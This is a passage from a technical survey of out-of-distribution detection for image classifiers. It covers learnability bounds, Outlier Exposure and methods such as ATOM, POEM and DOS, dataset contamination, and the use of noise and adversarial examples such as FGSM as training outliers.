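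These are worst-case results. They assume an adversary who can place the OOD data in any region the sample missed, and nobody does this in an ordinary benchmark. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data have convenient properties, or because the cases people test are closer to average than to worst. Fang and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

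### Assumptions that make the problem solvable

**A gap between ID and OOD data.** If every OOD input is more than a known distance $\tau$ from all ID data, a detector can accept anything within $\tau$ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an OOD input, and as the number of examples grows it accepts nearly all the ID data. If the ID data also have a known maximum diameter $R$, Garov and Chaudhuri give a number of examples that is enough for every such distribution. Their proof divides the space into fewer than

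$$\left(\frac{2\sqrt{d}\,R}{\tau}\right)^{d}$$

small cubes and asks for a training example in each cube that holds a significant share of the data. If $R$ is ten times $\tau$, the limit is 800 cubes in two dimensions and about $10^{18}$ in ten. So a problem can be learnable in theory and still need an impossible amount of data.

A practitioner can measure the distance from the in-distribution data to the outliers already collected, but the next outlier may be closer. There may also be no gap between in-distribution data and outliers. For example, brightness can increase in arbitrarily small steps, so acceptable photographs gradually become unacceptable ones. In representation space, the size of the gap depends on the network, and feature collapse would eliminate it.

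Fang and colleagues describe whether near OOD data can be detected as an open question. Garov and Chaudhuri give a partial answer: even without a gap between the ID and OOD data, detection is learnable if the two distributions don't overlap and there is a known limit on how fast the density of at least one of them changes. If the OOD density is zero on the ID data and can't rise abruptly, very little OOD data can lie right beside the ID data.

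This assumption is hard to check for OOD data, and simple failures violate it. A camera with its lens cap on produces nearly the same black picture every time, which puts all the OOD probability in a tiny region. The assumption could be placed on the ID data instead, but it also fails for real images if they lie exactly on a manifold with fewer dimensions than there are pixels, because they then have no density in pixel space.

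If the ID data fill a convex region, everything between two ID examples is also ID, so a detector can safely accept the convex hull of the training data. In two or more dimensions, Garov and Chaudhuri also require the ID data to have a density. Otherwise, nearly all the data could lie on the edge of a circle, and the hull of any finite sample would exclude nearly all of the data. Even with a density, no fixed number of examples is enough for every convex region.

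Photographs don't form a convex region in pixel space, because the average of two photographs is a double exposure, which is rarely a valid photograph. Convexity is harder to test in representation space because there may be no input whose representation is the midpoint between those of two photographs.

Fang and colleagues prove that when the ID and OOD distributions don't overlap, a large enough fully connected network can learn OOD detection if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. This condition is easy to check, and digital images satisfy it. But there are about $10^{1888}$ possible 784-pixel images with 256 shades of grey, so the guarantee is of no practical use.

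**An ID region with a known shape.** The theorem by Chen and colleagues, in which the ID data come from a Gaussian distribution and the detector is a ball, does include outliers in training. It also gives a number of outliers that is enough. Suppose that a fraction $\nu$ of the auxiliary data lies on the sphere around the ID data, an equal fraction is really ID data, and the rest is very far away. After a step that keeps only outliers at a suitable distance from the estimated centre, a good detector results with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the number of auxiliary examples is at least

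$$n' \ge \frac{e^{C\gamma^4}}{\nu^2\eta^2}\,\log\frac{d\sigma}{\delta}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the margin between ID and OOD data, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the ID data, $C$ is a large constant, and $\eta$ is the lowest density of outliers anywhere on the sphere, relative to a uniform spread. In the earlier example with 10,000 dimensions, $\gamma^4$ is 100, so the exponential is about $3 \times 10^{43}$ even if $C$ is only 1.

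The number of auxiliary examples needed is much smaller when the outliers are spread uniformly over the sphere. The average of the outliers is then close to the centre of the ID data, and about $d/(\nu^2\gamma^2)$ are enough, ignoring constants and logarithms. If a tenth of the auxiliary data lies on the sphere, that comes to about 100,000 in the same example.

This is far less than the $2^{10{,}000}$ from the covering bound, because a ball has only a centre and a radius to learn, and the assumed shape determines the boundary in every direction between the outliers. The reduction disappears if the ID region isn't a ball.

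A practitioner can partly check this assumption. In 128 dimensions, about 95% of the points from such a Gaussian have distances from the centre within roughly 13% of the average, so a much wider spread would rule out the Gaussian. It's harder to check that the outliers leave no side of the sphere empty, because that would again mean inspecting more than $10^{38}$ 30-degree patches of a 128-dimensional sphere.

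## Choosing an existing dataset as the outlier set

When an outlier set can't cover every direction around the in-distribution representations, it is still possible to collect a large set of real data and rely on the network to generalise from it. This is the original form of Outlier Exposure, and it works well on average for small photographs. However, results vary widely depending on what the dataset contains and which of its examples the network trains on.

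### Outlier Exposure on images

Hendrycks and colleagues tested OE with five image datasets as the ID data. For SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they took outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images. All four datasets have images 32 pixels wide. That resolution was too low for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 object classes, and Places365, which has 365 scene classes. For these two, they used ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 classes. They first removed from it the 1,000 classes of the standard ImageNet, which include Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes and the classes of some test outliers.

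For the CIFAR datasets and Tiny ImageNet, they trained a classifier without outliers for 100 epochs (passes through the ID training data). They then trained a copy for ten more epochs with the confidence loss, updating every layer and starting at a hundredth of the original learning rate. The table gives averages over eight or nine sets of test outliers. The outlier score is the negative of the top class probability, and FPR95 treats OOD examples as the positive class.

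| ID data | FPR95 without OE | FPR95 with OE | AUROC without OE | AUROC with OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 6.3% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 | 63.5% | 28.2% | 66.5% | 90.6% |

The extra training raised the CIFAR-10 network's classification error rate only slightly, from 5.16% to 5.27%. Including the outliers from the first epoch worked better, with an error rate of 4.26% and an FPR95 of 6.15%. In their main experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues added the outliers late in training because including them from the start takes more time and sometimes more memory.

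Scoring inputs by the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the full output, instead of by the top class probability, also lowered FPR95 from 14.0% to 7.5% for Tiny ImageNet and from 28.2% to 19.6% for Places365. The top class probability does not reflect how the remaining probability is spread, although the confidence loss trains the network to spread it evenly.

OE also improved PixelCNN++, a model that uses no class labels and estimates how probable an image is, one pixel at a time. After training on CIFAR-10, it gave images of house numbers higher probabilities than CIFAR-10 images, so treating improbable images as outliers gave an AUROC of 15.8%, far worse than guessing. Two epochs of OE raised the AUROC to 75.8%.

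The averages in the table include easy cases. For four of the five ID datasets, three of the eight test sets are computer-generated noise or blobs. The gains were much smaller when the test outliers were new classes of the same general kind of picture:

- A CIFAR-10 classifier tested on CIFAR-100 improved from an FPR95 of 43.5% to 28.0%.
- A CIFAR-100 classifier tested on CIFAR-10 improved only from 64.9% to 62.1%, and its AUROC from 75.4% to 75.7%.
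- A Places365 classifier tested on 69 other kinds of scene went from 87.3% to 87.5%, which is slightly worse.

The last result may reflect a gap in the outlier set. ImageNet-22K consists mainly of pictures of objects, so it probably contains few outliers that fall between one kind of scene and another.

### Variety matters more than size

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried several poorer outlier sets. When they used training images with added Gaussian noise as outliers, the network quickly memorised the statistical pattern of the noise and got no better at detecting other kinds of outliers. Images from a generative model also worked less well than real ones.

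One study tested the effect of variety by training CIFAR-10 classifiers with outliers from 10, 30 or 50 CIFAR-100 classes. It measured AUPR, the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when a detector catches most outliers and few of its alarms are false. The test data had one OOD image for every five ID images, so random guessing would score about 17%. Average AUPR rose from 78.5% with 10 classes to 85.1% with 30, but only to 85.3% with 50.

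Each CIFAR-100 class has 500 training images, so adding classes may also have added images. Two other findings separate variety from size more clearly. Cutting the Tiny Images outliers to 50,000 made a negligible difference to detection, but a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved when its outlier set was CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in only ten classes. The full 80 million Tiny Images were also unnecessary, because the short extra training used only about 1% of them.

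The training outliers didn't have to resemble the test outliers. Training a house-number classifier with natural photographs as outliers made it better at detecting emojis (FPR95 fell from 11.4% to 0.3%) and photographed letters (6.4% to 0.1%).

Emphasizing outliers close to the ID data had mixed results. The researchers gave more weight during training to hard outliers, the ones the network handled worst. This improved detection of the hardest test outliers but slightly worsened detection of images without plausible local detail, such as noise. They concluded that close outliers are not necessarily sufficient for training a detector.

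Photographs of landscapes and animals don't look similar to house numbers, but using them as training outliers was enough for near-perfect detection. The test outliers were also far from house numbers, and a loose boundary is enough to reject distant inputs. Outlier Exposure (OE) helped much less where a tight boundary was necessary, as with CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. These results are therefore compatible with the argument that outliers should surround the ID data.

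Variety may also provide coverage indirectly. A random sample from a highly varied collection contains outliers in many directions and at many distances, including some near the boundary. Fifty thousand images of only ten kinds of object probably leave more directions around CIFAR-100 uncovered. The small loss on noise is also consistent with this explanation, because concentrating on the hardest outliers reduces the influence of distant ones. Hendrycks and colleagues didn't measure where their outliers lay in representation space, so the explanation is untested.

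### When the outlier set is too narrow

A detector trained with a narrow outlier set can perform worse than one trained with none. This happened in an experiment where Lee and colleagues used SVHN and CIFAR-10 as outlier sets for each other. The table shows the share of each kind of test outlier that the detectors caught while accepting 95% of the ID data.

| ID data | Test outliers | Trained without outliers | Trained with outliers |
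|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 (same source as the outlier set) | 47.4% | 99.9% |
| SVHN | TinyImageNet | 49.0% | 100.0% |
| SVHN | LSUN | 46.3% | 100.0% |
| SVHN | Gaussian noise | 56.1% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (same source as the outlier set) | 13.7% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 13.6% | 9.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 14.0% | 10.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 2.8% | 3.3% |

The second detector would look almost perfect to a builder who tested it only on new house numbers. Classification accuracy also showed no sign of a problem, rising slightly from 80.1% to 80.6%. The problem appeared only in tests on outliers from other sources, such as TinyImageNet, where AUROC fell from 39.6% to 31.8%.

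Those AUROC values are below 50% even without outliers, so this network was an unusually poor detector. The CIFAR-10 network of Hendrycks and colleagues had an average AUROC of 89.3% before OE. A bad outlier set might therefore harm a better network less. But the SVHN outliers didn't help even though Lee and colleagues chose settings such as the weight of the outlier term using 1,000 images from each OOD dataset, which a builder facing unknown outliers couldn't do.

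The two halves of the table also show that how varied the outlier set must be depends on the ID data. House numbers all look similar, so a network can use the same few features to separate them from almost any photograph. CIFAR-10 contains animals and vehicles against varied backgrounds, and the features that separate these images from digits do little to separate them from other photographs.

### Selecting outliers from a large pool

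A varied collection contains many outliers that the network already rejects easily, and training on them changes little. Several methods therefore score a large pool of candidates during training and use only the most informative ones. ATOM, POEM and DOS all repeat the selection as the network changes, but they select candidates by different criteria.

**ATOM skips the most ID-like candidates and trains on the next most ID-like.** ATOM, by Chen and colleagues, adds a reject class to the classifier. Before each epoch, it draws 400,000 candidates from the pool and sorts them by the current network's reject-class probability, lowest first. It then skips the first fraction $q$ of the list and trains on the next 100,000. With $q = 1/8$, it uses the candidates ranked 50,001 to 150,000.

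ATOM also makes small adversarial changes to half of the outliers in each batch, so that the network learns to reject tampered outliers too. To isolate the effect of selection, Chen and colleagues compared ATOM with a version that kept these changes but chose outliers at random. Selection reduced FPR95 (with ID as positive) from 2.65% to 1.69% for CIFAR-10 and from 51.50% to 32.30% for CIFAR-100.

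The fraction to skip was hard to choose in advance. They chose a half for CIFAR-100 using separate validation outliers, although skipping an eighth would have given 26.91% on the test outliers. The choice of pool made a bigger difference. Replacing 80 Million Tiny Images with a shrunken version of ImageNet cut the CIFAR-100 figure from 32.30% to 15.49%.

**POEM looks for candidates near an estimated boundary.** Ming and colleagues added a second output to the network, a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation:

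$$s(x) = w \cdot h(x)$$

A high positive $s(x)$ means that $x$ looks like an outlier, a strongly negative $s(x)$ means that it looks ID, and the estimated boundary is where $s(x) = 0$. POEM gives each candidate the boundary score $-|s(x)|$, which is highest at the boundary. If three candidates have $s(x)$ values of 4, 0.2 and −3, their estimated probabilities of being outliers are 98%, 55% and 5%, and POEM gives the second candidate the highest score. A rule that took the most ID-like candidate would choose the third, which might be a real ID example.

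The weights $w$ are themselves uncertain, especially early in training. If the method always used its best estimate, it could keep returning to one stretch of boundary and never discover that the estimate was wrong elsewhere. POEM therefore keeps a probability distribution over possible weights and draws a new set from it each epoch, a technique known as Thompson sampling. An epoch has four steps:

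1. Draw $w$ from the current distribution.
2. Score 400,000 candidates and keep the 50,000 with the highest boundary scores.
3. Train the network for one epoch on these outliers and the ID data.
4. Update the distribution over $w$, using recent representations of both ID data and outliers.

The update is ordinary Bayesian linear regression, with a target of 3 for outliers and −3 for ID data. These correspond to outlier probabilities of about 95% and 5%. With the representations as the columns of a matrix $\Phi$, the targets in a vector $y$, noise variance $\sigma^2$ and prior covariance $\Sigma$, the new distribution is

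$$w \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\sigma^{-2}\Sigma_p^{-1}\Phi y,\; \Sigma_p^{-1}\big), \qquad \Sigma_p = \sigma^{-2}\Phi\Phi^{\top} + \Sigma^{-1}$$

The covariance $\Sigma_p^{-1}$ is small in directions where the network has produced many representations and large where it has produced few. In directions with few representations, the drawn weights vary from epoch to epoch, and so does the set of candidates that appear near the boundary.

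Ming and colleagues report that POEM reduced FPR95 by a relative 42.0% for CIFAR-10 and 24.2% for CIFAR-100, compared with training on the most ID-like candidates. Training on those candidates gave an FPR95 of 4.38% for CIFAR-10, so the reduction there was less than two percentage points. POEM's estimated boundary is also flat in any one epoch, so its outliers can surround the ID data only as the weights and the representation change over many epochs.

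**DOS takes one candidate from each cluster.** It does this because the hardest candidates tend to be similar to one another. In an experiment that grouped a pool of outliers into six clusters and selected the hardest outliers, the most represented cluster supplied nearly twice as many as the least represented.

At every training step, DOS computes the representations of a group of candidates and scales each to length 1. After scaling, (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) both become (0.6, 0.8), so only direction matters. Outliers often have shorter representations than ID data, and without scaling, these differences in length would distort the clusters. DOS then divides the candidates into one cluster for each outlier needed in the batch (64 in the experiments) and takes the candidate with the lowest reject-class probability from each cluster. The clustering takes about 12% of the time for a training step.

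DOS still includes outliers from distant clusters in the batch, so it also keeps some of the easy outliers that hard selection would discard. But the clusters divide up the pool and don't correspond to the sides of the ID region. If the pool has no outliers on one side, DOS can't supply them.

The DOS experiments compare three ways of choosing outliers for networks that all use a reject class. The table gives average FPR95, with in-distribution (ID) inputs as the positive class.

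| ID data | Pool | Random | Most ID-like | One per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 300,000 Tiny Images | 39.9% | 50.2% | 24.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Shrunken ImageNet | 7.6% | 8.0% | 3.2% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | The other 990 classes | 28.5% | 52.6% | 20.7% |

Choosing the most ID-like candidates was worse than choosing at random in all three cases, which conflicts with the results of Chen and colleagues. Pool size may be part of the reason, because repeatedly selecting the most ID-like images from a small pool returns the same ones. Chen and colleagues drew new candidates from tens of millions of images, whereas the first row uses a subset of 300,000 because the owners of 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew the full dataset over offensive content.

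POEM was also sensitive to the choice of pool. In the same experiments, its FPR95 with shrunken ImageNet was 6.9%, compared with 9.4% for training on random outliers with a similar loss. With the 300,000 Tiny Images, its FPR95 was 55.7%, compared with 37.7% for random outliers, and its classification accuracy was 63.4%, down from 75.6% for a network trained without outliers.

Comparisons between methods are safer within a single set of experiments, because papers can report very different figures for the same method. For CIFAR-100 and shrunken ImageNet, Ming and colleagues reported 15.14% for POEM, more than twice the figure for POEM in *DOS*.

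### When the pool contains ID examples

A large web collection usually contains some ID examples, a problem known as contamination. Training then pushes the network toward confident predictions on ID training images and uncertain predictions on similar images in the outlier set.

With the confidence loss, it is possible to work out the compromise. Suppose a fraction $c$ of the outlier set comes from the ID distribution, and no other outliers resemble ID data. For an ID input with an unambiguous label, an ideal network would give the correct class the probability

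$$f_y(x) = \frac{1 + \lambda c / K}{1 + \lambda c}$$

With ten classes and $\lambda = 0.5$, 1% contamination lowers this probability from 100% to 99.6%, which hardly matters, while 8% contamination lowers it to 96.5%.

The effect is larger when the contamination is concentrated in one class. Suppose the 8% is all cats, and cats make up a tenth of the ID data. Contamination is then ten times as dense near the cats, and the probability for the correct class falls to about 74%. A detector that must accept 95% of ID data has to accept at least half of the cats, so its threshold can't be higher than about 74%. It therefore accepts every outlier with a top probability above that, even those that look nothing like cats.

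Selecting hard outliers makes contamination worse because any ID examples among the candidates rank as the hardest. If 1% of 400,000 candidates are ID, there are 4,000 of them. A random selection of 50,000 would contain about 500 (1%), while the 50,000 most ID-like candidates could include all 4,000 (8%).

Builders have several defences, none of them complete:

- **Removing copies.** Taking the CIFAR images out of Tiny Images, as Hendrycks and colleagues did, still leaves other photographs of cats and trucks. The collection has many, since it is also where CIFAR's creators found their images.
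- **Removing classes.** If the pool has labels, the builder can drop every class that overlaps with the ID classes, as with the thousand classes taken out of ImageNet-22K. This relies on the labels being accurate and on someone deciding whether a pickup truck counts as a truck.
- **Skipping the hardest candidates.** ATOM's fraction $q$ does this without labels, but it also discards any real boundary outliers among the skipped candidates.
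- **Selecting near the boundary.** POEM's score passes over candidates that look strongly ID. This works only if its estimate of the boundary is already good enough to recognise them.

Chen and colleagues didn't need to skip the hardest candidates when they used shrunken ImageNet, which has few near-duplicates of their ID data. But using those candidates requires care, because ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog and CIFAR-10 has a dog class. Unless the builder removes ImageNet's dogs, the network learns to accept dogs that look like CIFAR-10 photographs and reject dogs that look like shrunken ImageNet photographs. This wouldn't lower the score on a benchmark that takes all its ID test images from CIFAR-10, but the detector might reject ordinary dogs photographed with a different camera.

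### Detectors with and without outliers

Much of OE's reported gain is measured against the top class probability of a normally trained network, a baseline that other detectors beat without using outliers. Some of these detectors only change the score, while others change how the network trains on ID data.

Ming and colleagues tested methods that train with and without outliers. On CIFAR-10, the top class probability had an FPR95 of 58.98% (with ID as positive), and OE reduced it to 9.66%. SSD+, which trains on ID data alone to bring the representations of each class together, reached 7.22%, but it took four times as many epochs as the other methods. On CIFAR-100, SSD+ did worse than OE, with 38.32% compared with 19.54%.

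*DOS* provides a broader comparison. In the next table, the "best other score" is the best of several scores, other than the top class probability, that use no outliers. For CIFAR-100 it is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a representation is from each class average, adjusted for the spread of the data. For the ten ImageNet classes it is ReAct, which limits unusually high values in the representation. For CLIP, a network trained on a broad collection of images and text, it is ODIN.

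| ID data and network | Outlier pool | Top class probability | Best other score | OE | One outlier per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 300,000 Tiny Images | 83.0% | 49.4% | 47.1% | 24.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Shrunken ImageNet | 83.0% | 49.4% | 10.0% | 3.2% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | The other 990 classes | 67.0% | 31.4% | 23.8% | 20.7% |
| Ten ImageNet classes, CLIP | The other 990 classes | 23.4% | 9.5% | 4.1% | 3.4% |

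With the 300,000 Tiny Images, OE was only about two points better than the Mahalanobis distance, while POEM and the most ID-like selection were worse. With shrunken ImageNet, all three were roughly 40 points better than the Mahalanobis distance. Whether to train with outliers therefore depends on which outliers are available and how the builder selects them.

Choosing the best score after seeing the test results makes detectors that don't use outliers look better than they would in practice, where the score must be chosen in advance. OE was more consistent than the Mahalanobis distance, which was the best alternative for CIFAR-100 but the worst for the ten ImageNet classes, with an FPR95 of 87.4%.

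The last two rows suggest that a better network can help more than a better outlier set. CLIP with ODIN had a lower FPR95 than the network trained from scratch with carefully selected outliers (9.5% versus 20.7%). Outliers still helped CLIP, but by about six percentage points instead of eleven. CLIP's original training images may well have included pictures similar to the test outliers, so it isn't clear that its advantage would extend to outliers that are new to it.

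### Larger datasets

Wang and colleagues compared detectors on the usual small datasets and on larger ones. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with OE performed best on almost every set of test outliers, often with nearly perfect results. The larger tests used ImageNet as the ID data and separated two kinds of shift: new classes from a bigger version of ImageNet, and familiar classes in corrupted or stylised pictures. OE performed poorly in these larger tests, where scores that depend on the length of the representation, such as the highest logit, were more reliable.

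They attribute OE's success on small datasets largely to overlap between its training outliers and the test outliers, as measured by distances between representations. Auxiliary data that reflects the whole range of possible shifts is hard to find for a dataset as broad as ImageNet.

This seems to contradict Hendrycks and colleagues, who found that the training outliers don't need to resemble the test outliers. Their evidence comes mainly from house numbers and handwritten digits, where the ID data are very uniform and detection was already good without outliers. Training and test outliers can also produce similar representations without sharing any images, so removing duplicates doesn't rule out overlap.

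*DOS* reports CIFAR-100 results on two test sets of larger photographs shrunk to CIFAR's size. With the Tiny Images subset as the outlier pool, OE had an FPR95 of 45.7% on one and 48.6% on the other. With shrunken ImageNet as the pool, it had 0.0% on both. The network may have learned to detect traces of shrinking, which the training and test outliers shared. That can't be the whole explanation, because FPR95 also fell from 34.1% to 0.6% on a test set of cropped photographs.

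The good results for ten ImageNet classes don't show that OE works at full scale either. That experiment used large photographs, but it had 990 other ImageNet classes to use as outliers, including close relatives of the ten. A classifier for all thousand classes leaves none to use as outliers. As the ID data gets broader, less nearby data remains to serve as an outlier set, and more of any general web collection is itself ID and would contaminate that set.

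### When a real dataset is good enough

A builder can judge a candidate dataset by training the same network with and without it. The dataset is good enough if it meets these conditions:

- It improves detection of several kinds of outlier that it doesn't contain, including new classes that resemble the ID classes. Good results on held-out examples from the same dataset count for little, as the CIFAR-10 detector trained on house numbers showed.
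- The improvement remains when the comparison is with the best available score that needs no outliers.
- It is varied. For CIFAR-10, most of the benefit came from about 30 classes, and 50,000 varied images did nearly as well as a much larger supply, but a broader task may need more.
- The builder can remove the ID examples, by label or by inspecting the candidates that the network finds hardest.
- Its examples have gone through the same processing as the ID data, including resizing, cropping and compression, so that the network can't separate the two by a trace of the processing.
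- Classification accuracy stays about the same.

For the first comparison, the builder needs validation outliers that are not used in training or the final test. Hendrycks and colleagues made theirs through simple edits to ID images, such as averaging two photographs, shuffling the patches of one or inverting its colours. These outliers are suitable for setting the weight $\lambda$ but a poor substitute for new classes.

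Using no outlier dataset is better when the only one available is narrow and unlike the outliers expected in use, or when the builder can't separate it from the ID data. The same applies when the ID data are so broad that every available outlier is either very distant or arguably ID. In these cases, a strong pretrained network with a score that needs no outliers is a safer starting point, and it doesn't change the classifier's accuracy.

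## Generating outliers from training inputs: noise, adversarial examples and generative models

A builder with no suitable dataset can make outliers out of the training inputs. The simplest way is to add noise to them. It is also possible to alter them along the network's own gradients, or to train a generative model on them and sample from the edge of what it has learned. Each method rests on an assumption about which changes take an input out of the distribution. (Some methods create representations instead of inputs, and the next section covers those.)

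### Added noise

A noisy outlier is a training input with an independent random number added to each of its components. The assumption is that noise moves the input just outside the distribution in a random direction, so enough noisy copies will cover every side. This worked for Hafner and colleagues when their network had a single input and each band of data had only two ends. When Hendrycks and colleagues tried it on photographs, the network memorised the noise, though they limit this conclusion to complex in-distribution data.

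A network would memorise noise because a noisy photograph of a dog has the same content as a clean one but the opposite target output, so only the noise distinguishes them. Noise is also easy to detect. Neighbouring pixels in a patch of clear sky are almost equal, but if pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives the difference between neighbours a standard deviation of 0.14. A first-layer filter that subtracts each pixel from the next can measure this, and a CIFAR image has about a thousand positions to average over. Once the network has such a filter, the outlier loss is near its minimum and there is little left to learn. A clean photograph of an elephant doesn't trigger the filter, so the network still accepts it as in-distribution.

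Noise also moves an image very little in the directions that would change what it depicts, and almost all of the movement just makes it grainier. A CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves it about 5.5 units in total, but typically only 0.1 units along any single direction fixed in advance, such as the one from dogs towards wolves.

Images of pure noise make fairly weak outliers. Lee and colleagues trained classifiers of house numbers with several outlier sets and found that photographs from TinyImageNet or LSUN improved detection more than synthetic noise did.

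### A gradient step on the input

An adversarial example moves much further in a direction that matters to the classifier. Ordinary training keeps the input fixed and changes the weights, while an adversarial attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the input. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, describe an attack as a search for the altered input $\tilde{x}$ that minimises

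$$L\big(P(y \mid \tilde{x}),\, t\big) + \delta(x, \tilde{x})$$

Here $\delta$ is the distance from the original input, and $t$ is a class. In a targeted attack, $t$ is a wrong class the attacker chooses, and $L$ is the negative log of its probability, so minimising $L$ makes that class more probable. In an untargeted attack, $t$ is the class the network currently predicts, and $L$ is the log of its probability, so minimising $L$ makes that class less probable. The distance may be the sum of the absolute changes to the pixels ($L_1$), the Euclidean distance ($L_2$) or the largest change to any pixel ($L_\infty$).

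Many attacks replace the distance term with a fixed limit $\epsilon$, called the perturbation budget. With the $L_\infty$ distance, no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) spends the whole budget in one step:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(x, y)\big)$$

The classification loss $\ell$ is high when the network gives the correct class $y$ a low probability. Its gradient contains one number per pixel, which is positive if brightening that pixel raises the loss. FGSM therefore brightens every pixel whose number is positive and darkens every pixel whose number is negative. Iterative attacks take many smaller steps, recompute the gradient after each one and keep the total change within the budget.

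A worked example needs only four pixels and two classes, A and B. Suppose that a linear classifier gives A a lead over B of

$$s = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + x_3 - 2x_4$$

so that the probability of A is $1/(1+e^{-s})$. The image $(0.8, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2)$ belongs to class A. It has $s = 0.8$, so the classifier gives A a probability of 69%.

1. The loss is $-\log P(A)$. Its gradient is $-(1-0.69)$ times the weights, or $(-0.62, 0.93, -0.31, 0.62)$.
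2. The signs are $(-1, +1, -1, +1)$.
3. With $\epsilon = 0.15$, the new image is $(0.65, 0.45, 0.35, 0.35)$.
4. The lead is now $s = -0.4$. The probability of A has fallen to 40%, and the classifier answers B.

All four changes lower $s$, by a total of $0.15 \times (2+3+1+2) = 1.2$. If the signs were random, the changes would partly cancel, and $s$ would typically change by about 0.64. This ratio grows with the number of pixels, and for 3,072 equally weighted pixel values, the gradient step changes $s$ about 55 times as much as random changes of the same size. A change too small to see can therefore alter the classifier's answer when noise of the same strength does not.

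### Three ways to train on adversarial examples

In papers, "training on adversarial examples" can mean any of three things, one of which is the opposite of building an outlier set.

Ordinary adversarial training keeps the true label of an altered image, so in the worked example it would train the classifier to answer A for the altered image too. The network learns to give the same answer for images near each training image, which makes it harder to attack but also enlarges the region it accepts.

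A builder who wants boundary outliers gives the altered image an uncertain target instead. With the confidence loss, the target would be 50% for each class. After a step of 0.15, the classifier's probabilities are 40% and 60%, and the loss is 0.71. This is barely above its minimum of 0.69, so training on the example would change the classifier very little. A step of 0.4 would take the classifier to 92% for B and raise the loss to 1.29, but it might also produce an image that actually looks like class B. Adversarial examples are useful as outliers only if the network becomes confidently wrong before the image reaches another class's data, which often happens with deep image classifiers.

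In *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, Malinin and Gales chose a target between these two, set through the parameters of the Dirichlet distribution that a Prior Network outputs. For an input from class $c$, the target parameter is $\beta + 1$ for $c$ and 1 for every other class. They suggest $\beta = 100$ for natural images and $\beta = 1$ for adversarially altered ones, while ordinary OOD images get $\beta = 0$. The table shows what these values imply for ten classes. Its last column is mutual information, the uncertainty score that the paper uses for detection, which is high when the Dirichlet distribution allows very different sets of class probabilities.

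| Training input | Target for the correct class | Mean probability, correct class | Mean probability, each other class | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural image | 101 | 91.8% | 0.9% | 0.03 |
| Adversarially altered image | 2 | 18.2% | 9.1% | 0.34 |
| OOD image | No correct class | – | 10.0% | 0.37 |

The target for an altered image still gives the correct class the highest probability, so it isn't uniform, but its uncertainty is almost as high as that of an OOD image. The training loss is the loss on natural images plus a weighted loss on altered images.

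Malinin and Gales made the training examples with targeted FGSM, then tested the networks against iterative attacks designed to change the prediction without raising the uncertainty score. Their main measure is the joint success rate, which is the share of attacks that both change the prediction and escape detection. They report it at the detection threshold where it equals the share of natural images wrongly flagged, so it can be at most 50%. After 1,000 iterations on CIFAR-10, the rate reached 50% for both an undefended network and an ordinary adversarially trained one, and 25% for the Prior Network. The improvement on CIFAR-100 was smaller.

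These results concern attack detection. For ordinary OOD detection, the same paper used real auxiliary datasets in training, so it provides no evidence that training on adversarial examples makes a network reject new classes.

The remaining use of adversarial examples is to make an existing outlier harder to detect. A gradient step changes the outlier so that the network is more likely to accept it, and training then teaches the network to reject the result. ATOM does this with half of its outliers. Vernekar and colleagues describe a related method that starts from images of random noise and lowers the network's confidence throughout a small neighbourhood of each one. Both methods need outliers to start from, so they can't replace an outlier set.

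### What makes this workable for images

Turning training inputs into outliers with a gradient step depends on four conveniences that image classification happens to offer:

- **Continuous inputs.** Raising a pixel from 0.30 to 0.45 gives another valid image. Raising a word by 0.15 has no meaning.
- **Usable gradients.** Every operation between the pixels and the loss is differentiable almost everywhere, so one backward pass gives a direction for each pixel.
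- **A meaningful distance.** If no pixel changes by more than a small amount, people see the same picture. The budget therefore gives the builder rough control over how close the outlier is.
- **Class labels.** The labels supply the loss that the gradient step increases. Without classes there is no class boundary to cross, and the builder needs some other score to follow.

Even for images, where the distance is meaningful, it is debatable whether a detector should flag an altered photograph that still looks like a dog. Someone worried about attackers would want it flagged, but someone who wants the classifier to tolerate small disturbances would not. In the second case, the photograph doesn't belong in the outlier set, which should contain only inputs to reject.

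### Where adversarial examples leave gaps

Malinin and Gales argue that a small adversarial change probably takes an image off the manifold of natural images. A classifier's boundaries extend beyond the manifold and may be much easier to cross there. An adversarial example that stayed on the manifold would be a natural picture that the classifier gets wrong, or a picture of another class that happens to be very close. If they are right, adversarial examples are mostly outliers that lie just off the paper in the ink-blot picture, and would not include outliers on the paper, such as wolves.

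The gradient further restricts the directions of the steps. For example, a linear classifier that separates two clusters of points centred at (−10, 0) and (10, 0) would use only the horizontal coordinate, so every untargeted step goes right from the left cluster and left from the right cluster. These steps produce no outliers above or below a cluster, or on its outer side.

The same thing happens at the last layer of a larger classifier. For the cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the representation is

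$$\nabla_h \ell = \sum_{j=1}^{K} (p_j - t_j)\, w_j$$

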